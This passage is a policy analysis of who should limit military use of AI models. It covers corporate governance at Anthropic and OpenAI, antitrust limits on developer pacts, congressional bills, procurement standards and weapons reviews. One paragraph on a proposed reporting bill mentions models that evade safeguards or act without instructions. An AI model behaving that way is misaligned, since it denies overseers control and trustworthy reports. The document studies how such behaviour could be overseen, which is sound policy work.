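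Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Outsiders cannot check the details because the trust agreement is not public (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). No public record shows that the trustees took part in the February 2026 decision. The limits survived because the founders who ran the company wanted them, and the present structure protects those founders more from outside shareholders than from each other.

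The OpenAI Foundation has more direct power on paper. Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, this non-profit has appointed the directors of the business that sells the company's models, and it can remove those directors. Its safety and security committee can halt the release of a model. OpenAI also promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its directors would consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. A lawyer could argue that letting a model direct weapons is such a question, but that argument is harder to make about a contract term on surveillance.

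OpenAI's foundation could replace directors who approved a military contract it opposed. That is unlikely, because almost the same people sat on both boards when the company restructured. Neither the foundation nor its committee has publicly objected to the Pentagon agreement. The attorneys general are more independent and could ask whether OpenAI had kept its promises, but they have no general power to approve its contracts.

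### Could developers hold a limit together?

If every capable developer insisted on the same limit, the buyer could not avoid it by switching developers. The signers of *We Will Not Be Divided* wanted this, and Sam Altman had told his staff that OpenAI shared Anthropic's concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. But each developer gains by accepting work the others refuse. Suppose, again with invented figures, that three developers would each earn $20 million from military work under a common limit. If one drops the limit and takes all the work, it earns $60 million and the other two earn nothing. Each developer therefore has to trust the others to keep the limit, which is hard to check because most of the contracts are secret.

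A company is more tempted to drop a limit when keeping it costs more. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's filing presents slower AI development as something the whole industry must do together, because Anthropic would not slow down alone. Yet Anthropic held its two military limits alone. It could lose its whole business by slowing down alone, while the Pentagon agreement it lost was worth a fraction of 1% of its revenue.

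Antitrust law makes an explicit pact among developers legally risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint refusal to deal with a customer is a classic example. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), about 100 lawyers in Washington had agreed to stop taking new court-appointed cases for poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held this illegal, even though the customer was a government and the lawyers argued that better pay would improve the defence of the poor.

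Developers could reply that they were not asking for a higher price, and a court might therefore examine the pact's effects before condemning it. But good intentions would not be enough to justify the pact. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous to allow. A pact that denied the military an unrestricted model on safety grounds would face much the same objection, and the government could bring the case itself.

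Developers can reach a common limit in several ways that carry less legal risk. Each can independently copy a limit that a competitor has published, as long as they have no agreement to do so. They can also develop shared tests for the reliability of weapons software, which each company then applies as it sees fit. The Pentagon can also offer every developer the same terms. Altman said in February that OpenAI had asked it to do this with the terms of OpenAI's agreement. That would have set minimum limits for all the contracts, but only those the Pentagon was willing to accept.

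Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers a little-known alternative. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored for national defence. The government used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to let medical suppliers coordinate, but it would presumably not sponsor an agreement that opposed its own any-lawful-use policy.

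Open-weight models would weaken a pact among the companies that sell closed models, even if the pact were lawful and every company joined. The military could use an open-weight model such as Nemotron instead, and would lose only the difference in quality between it and the best closed models. Removing this option would require a rule that also binds the military. Developers may lawfully lobby Congress together for such a rule, because courts have long protected joint petitions to the government from antitrust claims, even when the petitioners are competitors who would profit from the result.

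## Who should set the limits: developers, the military or legislatures?

Most people in this debate accept that a developer may refuse to sell its model to an armed force. They disagree about who decides what the force may do with a model after buying it. Pentagon leaders would leave that to the president and the officials he appoints. Developers such as Anthropic want a say because they know how their models fail and because existing law has gaps. Many lawyers and policy analysts want legislatures to decide, because a statute would bind every supplier and every later administration.

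The case for legislatures is the most convincing, but as of mid-November 2026 Congress had not passed its main bills on military AI. Until it does, some limits exist only in developers' contracts.

### The objection to a private veto

Hegseth and his supporters base their case on accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary and cut his budget, but neither can dismiss a software company's chief executive. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute made this case in the institute's response to Judge Lin's August ruling. He agreed with her that officials cannot end judicial review just by invoking national security, but argued that "profit-seeking corporations" should not define the terms of war. The institute's court brief added that a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage.

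Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 fighter and then tell it which missions to fly. He also asks readers who sympathise with Anthropic to imagine that xAI refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement under a different administration in 2029. The new president, he argues, should be free to drop xAI's technology. Anyone who wants Anthropic to govern how the state uses its product has to accept the same power for companies whose owners they distrust.

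The argument that elections give officials the right to decide supports Congress at least as well as the defence secretary, since voters elect Congress too. Accountability also depends on the public learning what officials did, and voters cannot judge a secret contract or a classified use. "Veto" is a strong word for a restriction that the Pentagon accepted in 2025 and escaped in 2026 by changing supplier.

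Suppliers also keep some control over products other than AI. Manufacturers, for example, often hold the technical data that soldiers need to repair their equipment. Both chambers of Congress put "right to repair" provisions in their defence bills for fiscal 2027, although the chair of the House Armed Services Committee doubted that major reforms would survive, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. The comparison with AI is limited, because a manufacturer that withholds a repair manual delays a mission but does not forbid it.

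### What a developer's knowledge justifies

A developer's knowledge gives it some authority on whether a model is reliable enough for a task, because reliability can depend on details that a commander would not guess. In early tests, the Maven Smart System correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). The system's accuracy fell to 30% in snow. A developer that knows its model fails in this way should tell the customer, and has good reason to refuse to supply it for targeting in winter.

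But this kind of knowledge is a better reason to require developers to warn the military than to give them a lasting power to forbid uses. Once the military has the test results, it can weigh the risk of a wrong target against the risk of acting too late, which is a military judgement. It can also run its own tests.

Technical knowledge supports the limit on surveillance even less. In a January essay, Amodei wrote that democracies should use AI for national defence except in ways "which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". That is a political judgement, which engineers are no better qualified to make than other citizens. Engineers may still decline to help build something they think is wrong, as Rotblat did at Los Alamos.

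A more persuasive argument is that a developer's contract can protect people where the law has gaps, until Congress closes them. Congress has known about one gap for years. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped intelligence and law enforcement agencies from buying much personal data without a warrant, but the Senate never voted on the bill.

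The government can reply that when Congress considers a bill and does not pass it, the existing law stands, and a company should not add to it. This reply would be stronger if the Senate had voted the bill down. A developer could also partly answer it by writing a limit that lapses when Congress passes a law on the same subject. The company would then be filling a gap in the law without claiming to overrule Congress.

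Congress has so far declined to protect developers that set such limits. Representative Sam Liccardo proposed an amendment to the Defense Production Act that would have stopped agencies from punishing a firm that restricts its products to protect Americans. It failed along party lines in March 2026, according to Newsmax's *Sen. Slotkin Introduces Bill Limiting Pentagon AI Use* (2026).

### Refusing a sale and governing use after it

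Thayer and Rozenshtein both accept that a company may decline the government's business. In Rozenshtein's view, Anthropic can keep its limits and the Pentagon can find another vendor, because "Neither side gets to conscript the other." The Pentagon went against this principle when it threatened to use the Defense Production Act and when it tried to make other companies stop dealing with Anthropic.

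A developer's limits on use after the sale are easiest to defend when they are in a contract the buyer signed. The military then knows what it is getting and can keep a second supplier for anything the contract forbids. An arrangement in which the company approves exceptions during an operation, which Michael said Anthropic had offered, is harder to defend. Nobody in the dispute defended secretly altering a model to enforce the developer's views.

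Governments also impose limits when they export weapons. Switzerland makes foreign governments that buy Swiss arms promise not to pass them on without its permission. In 2022 it refused to let Germany send Swiss-made ammunition for Gepard anti-aircraft guns to Ukraine. German ministers objected, but Germany kept its promise, and in early 2023 it ordered new ammunition from the German manufacturer Rheinmetall.

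A state can therefore accept a supplier's limit without giving up control of its own policy, as long as it knows the limit in advance and can buy elsewhere. But the Swiss limit came from an act of parliament and applied to every Swiss manufacturer, whereas Anthropic's managers set the company's limits, which bound only its own customers.

### Why contracts make weak public rules

Tillipman calls the present American system "regulation by contract" and considers it inadequate. A contract binds only the parties that signed it. In 2025 an analyst using Claude might have been barred from a task that a colleague could do with another company's model, although the risk to the public was the same. Most of these contracts are also secret, so the public cannot debate their terms.

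Contracts can change quickly and without a hearing. Altman announced OpenAI's new surveillance wording on social media, and Tillipman objects that no formal legal or governance review prompted it. She also thinks ending a contract is a poor way to govern, because it takes away the whole system, including uses nobody opposes, and comes after the forbidden use has happened.

Castro, in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, similarly wants Congress to set clear legal boundaries for military AI and the Pentagon to publish a doctrine on human control, auditing and accountability. Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could specify which systems the military may buy and what companies must or must not build into them. Congress could also use that power against a developer that appeals to it, by forbidding the refusals the developer wants to keep.

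Some critics doubt that Congress can control the military at all. Michael Klare, an arms control analyst, told Responsible Statecraft that a determined Pentagon "will always find a way to get around Congress". The history of Total Information Awareness partly supports him. This Pentagon research programme aimed to search huge collections of travel, financial and other records for signs of terrorism, and Congress cut off its funding in 2003. But the same law continued to fund some of the tools through a classified part of the budget, and *National Journal* reported in 2006 that work had continued at a research office based at the NSA.

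Still, Congress's 2003 law allowed officials to deploy the surviving tools only in military operations abroad, or for foreign intelligence conducted overseas or against people who were not US citizens. The law applied no matter who supplied the tools, while developers' contracts in 2026 set a similar limit for one model at a time.

### The public rules on offer

The table compares seven public rules that could replace or support developers' conditions. A US statute about the Pentagon applies to its secret programmes unless Congress exempts them, but outsiders can rarely check whether officials comply.

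| Rule | What it covers | Who enforces it | Does it reach classified use? | Status in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 | Autonomous weapons, other military AI and nuclear launch | Senior Pentagon officials, the Pentagon's test office and Congress | Yes | House and Senate negotiating |
| Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act | Killing without human authorisation, surveillance of Americans and nuclear launch | The Pentagon and Congress | Yes, with exceptions | Not passed |
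| Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Lethal targeting, cyber operations, nuclear weapons and domestic analysis of individuals | Very senior Pentagon officials and congressional committees | Yes | Not passed |
| Banks and Gillibrand's reporting bill | Security at large AI suppliers, but not the military's own conduct | The Pentagon | Yes, for suppliers with large enough contracts | Not passed |
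| Defence act for fiscal 2026 | Assessment of AI models and guidelines for buying them | The Pentagon | Probably | In force |
| Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions | New weapons and methods of warfare | Each country's own government | Yes | In force, but the United States has not joined |
| UK Investigatory Powers Act 2016 | Large sets of personal data held by intelligence agencies | Judicial commissioners | Yes | In force |

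### Autonomous weapons

In the first half of 2026, senators introduced at least six bills on military AI. Only one had a Republican sponsor, Tom Cotton. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee, which has a Republican majority, included a version of these proposals in its annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee relied mainly on a bill by the Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons and used much of another by Senator Mark Kelly.

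The committee's text would require operators to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would track failures and near misses in a central repository. The committee did not ban any class of autonomous weapon, and it urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

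The text would also turn the review process in Directive 3000.09 into law, a step that Small Wars Journal (2026) credits to Kelly. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could not then waive the reviews, because it cannot waive statutes.

The main weakness is the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the committee took from the directive. González, a critic of Slotkin's bill quoted by Responsible Statecraft, called similar wording in that bill a loophole that could make the law meaningless. The committee's rules on supervision and manual control make the phrase more specific, but they do not set a minimum time for a person to think.

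Just Security points out that the bills leave open how much time and information operators need for their judgement to be a real safeguard. The war with Iran showed why time matters. In a sworn declaration, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that a version of xAI's Grok had contributed to work in Maven that sent more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours, according to Just Security. A single team checking every target would have had under three minutes for each, whereas 20 teams sharing the work equally would have had almost an hour.

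Some bills the committee did not adopt are more precise about testing. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would require proof that an AI system used in applying force makes no more errors than trained human operators. Maven's early results would have failed that test, since it missed or misidentified 40% of tanks, while human analysts missed or misidentified 16%. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require tests in realistic settings with civilians present, which would reveal if a system recognises tanks well but mistakes buses for them. The bill by Kelly and Cotton would require the Pentagon to study whether soldiers who rely on AI lose the skill to check it.

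### Surveillance and nuclear launch

The committee's text offers less specific protection against domestic surveillance than the other Democratic bills. It does require privacy impact assessments, according to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*. Officials must describe privacy risks in these assessments, but the requirement does not necessarily stop them from taking those risks.

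If a Pentagon office used a model to analyse purchased location records on millions of Americans, the committee's text might only require it to assess the effect on privacy. Slotkin's bill would probably stop the analysis, because it would bar the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's U.S. Senate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, describes this kind of work more exactly. It defines "pattern-of-life analysis" as using data over time to infer people's habits, movements, associations or routines, and it treats domestic analysis of individuals as a "high-consequence" use. At a minimum, the office would need written approval from an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, after tests and a legal review, and would have to keep logs for later investigation.

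The Pentagon would also have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before it first deployed a category of high-consequence AI, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. A second targeting system might fall in the same category as the first and so need no new notice, even if it worked quite differently.

The bills govern the Pentagon, so any of these rules would apply to the NSA but leave other agencies, such as the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Department of Homeland Security, free to do the same analysis.

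The senators mostly agree on nuclear weapons. The committee's text would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Slotkin said her own bill aims to keep "a human" on the switch, according to CBS News' *Slotkin proposes legislation to limit Defense Department's use of AI*. The committee did not adopt Gillibrand's proposal to also ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, so under its text a president could lawfully order a strike on targets that a model had selected.

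### Waivers and who could sue

Several of these limits have exceptions. Klare thought the exceptions in Slotkin's bill and a similar one were very strict, because senior officials would have to give a credible account of the extraordinary circumstances. Congress was looser in an earlier defence act, which endorsed the Biden administration's safeguards for national security AI but kept agencies' wide discretion to waive them, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*.

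Courts would probably play a small part in enforcing the new rules. People the military secretly watches can rarely prove it, and without proof they usually cannot sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was certain to intercept their messages. A developer with a contract is better placed because it can sue over a breach, if it learns of one.

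Congress would therefore have to do most of the enforcement itself, mainly through money and hearings. It can use quite specific measures. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the Senate bill restricts some officials' travel until they meet Congress's objectives. Such a limit directly affects the people responsible, and Congress can apply it without proving its case to a judge, though it seems trivial next to a forbidden surveillance programme.

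### The defence bill in December

The National Defense Authorization Act is the annual law that sets Pentagon policy and authorises its spending. In June the House committee approved its version for fiscal 2027 by 44 votes to 12 and the Senate committee by 18 to 9, as MeriTalk reported. The full House passed its bill in July. In the Senate, a motion to advance the bill failed on 14 July because it received 50 votes, with 46 against, and needed 60 (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026).

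Senate Democrats objected to the level of spending and to the war with Iran, according to the law firm Holland & Knight in Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Staff from the two chambers still began reconciling the bills in September. On 17 November the firm expected no floor vote before December. Senator Tim Kaine told reporters that Congress would settle the bill and the defence budget at the same time (Defense Daily's *Kaine*). The bill therefore appears to have entered December unfinished.

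Holland & Knight does not list military AI among the major disputes. The negotiators may have found the AI rules easier to settle or had no time to address them. Advocates were still pressing for stronger rules in October, when the Center for American Progress asked Congress to put robust safeguards in the final bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026).

If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, the bills will lapse and the new Congress will have to start again. Democrats, who sponsored nearly all the AI bills, will then control both chambers, so the next version could be stricter. But President Trump could veto it, and an override requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Congress overrode his veto of the defence act for fiscal 2021.

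### The October bill on commercial models

In October 2026 Gillibrand and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed a different kind of rule, which would make large AI suppliers report to the Pentagon. The bill would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to other conditions, and would give the defence secretary 180 days to write the detailed regulations (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

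A covered company would have to disclose who has access to its models' weights, how it protects them, and whether its models have evaded safeguards or acted without instructions. It would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report a material weakness or worrying behaviour in a model. It would also have to certify at least every 90 days that its information was still accurate and complete.

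The bill would place almost no limit on what the military does with AI, but it could reduce the need for exclusions like Anthropic's. Pentagon officials feared that the company might hide harmful behaviour in an update, and regular disclosures would let them ask about changes before deciding whether to remove a supplier. A company could still file a false report, but doing so would make it easier to punish.

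The threshold might miss some important suppliers. A developer may have no large Pentagon deal of its own if its model reaches the military only inside a prime contractor's product, as Claude first did.

### Testers and inspectors general

The Senate committee would give much of the technical checking to the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983 to test weapons independently of the people who develop them. The director would have to ensure that autonomous weapons meet much the same testing standard that Directive 3000.09 already sets. Because the office is inside the Pentagon, it can test classified systems.

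The office may not have enough people to do so. Hegseth ordered cuts of about half its staff in May 2025, and the administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 would reduce its funding by two-thirds. AI would add to its work, since each new version of a model can behave differently from the last. If Congress passed the new duty without restoring the money, the office would probably have to rely more on the developers' own test results.

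Inspectors general investigate waste, abuse and illegal conduct inside government departments. The Pentagon's inspector general can examine secret programmes and would be a natural choice to receive a developer's complaint about a forbidden use. But an inspector general can only report and recommend, not order a unit to stop using a model.

The defence secretary can also block an investigation by the inspector general to protect sensitive operational plans, intelligence or other national security matters, although the inspector general must then inform Congress. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials. Because the president can remove the inspector general so easily, the office is a weak check on a use that the president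 wants.

### Setting limits through procurement

A government can also set limits when it buys military AI, without waiting for a new law. Goussac and Boulanin advise defence ministries to publish what they expect from every supplier, including acceptable error rates, the documents a supplier must provide and how it must test its product. Suppliers could then design for those requirements from the start, which costs less than changing a finished system.

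The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), by Anke Allenhöfer, explains how a tender could do this. Allenhöfer is a lawyer at a defence technology company and a reserve officer in the German armed forces. She would disqualify any product that did not comply with the laws of war, and award points for qualities such as how easily an auditor can trace a decision.

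Awarding points for auditability can change which company wins. Suppose company A scores 90 for performance, 90 for price and 30 for auditability, while company B scores 85, 80 and 90. If performance and price each count for half, A wins by 90 to 82.5. If they each count for 40% and auditability for 20%, B wins by 84 to 78. Companies that expected such scoring would have a commercial reason to build models that auditors can check.

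Allenhöfer also wants contracts to require a new legal review whenever an update changes a system significantly, and to oblige the manufacturer to make any changes required as a result. Repeated reviews would suit AI better than a single review before purchase.

The US defence act for fiscal 2026 already calls for a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models and for department-wide guidelines on buying them, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Those standards could eventually do some of what Goussac and Boulanin recommend. But the military writes and enforces its own procurement standards, so they restrain it only as far as its leaders want. Hegseth used the same power over procurement to require any-lawful-use clauses.

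Tillipman's criticism of contracts therefore applies fully to private terms that officials negotiate with one company at a time, but less to published standards for all bidders, which at least treat suppliers alike and let the public see the rules.

### Weapons reviews and data warrants abroad

Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a government that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use. More than 170 countries, including Germany and Britain, have joined the protocol. The duty also covers secret weapons. But each government reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. Lawyers also disagree about whether software that only advises a commander counts as a weapon or method of warfare. The United States reviews new weapons under its own policy.

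Britain has a stronger arrangement for personal data. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an intelligence agency normally needs a warrant to keep or examine a large dataset that is mostly about people it has no interest in. A minister issues the warrant, and a judicial commissioner, who must have held high judicial office, has to approve it. The rule applies even if the agency bought the data. In 2024 Parliament added a lighter procedure for datasets in which people expect little or no privacy.

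A British intelligence agency that bought location records on several million people would probably need a full warrant before it could give them to a language model. A judge would examine the request in secret before the search began, and would have no commercial interest in the decision. The warrant requirement would apply whichever company had supplied the model, but only to the intelligence agencies. A British army unit that bought the same records would only have to follow ordinary data protection law, which has wide exemptions for national security and defence.
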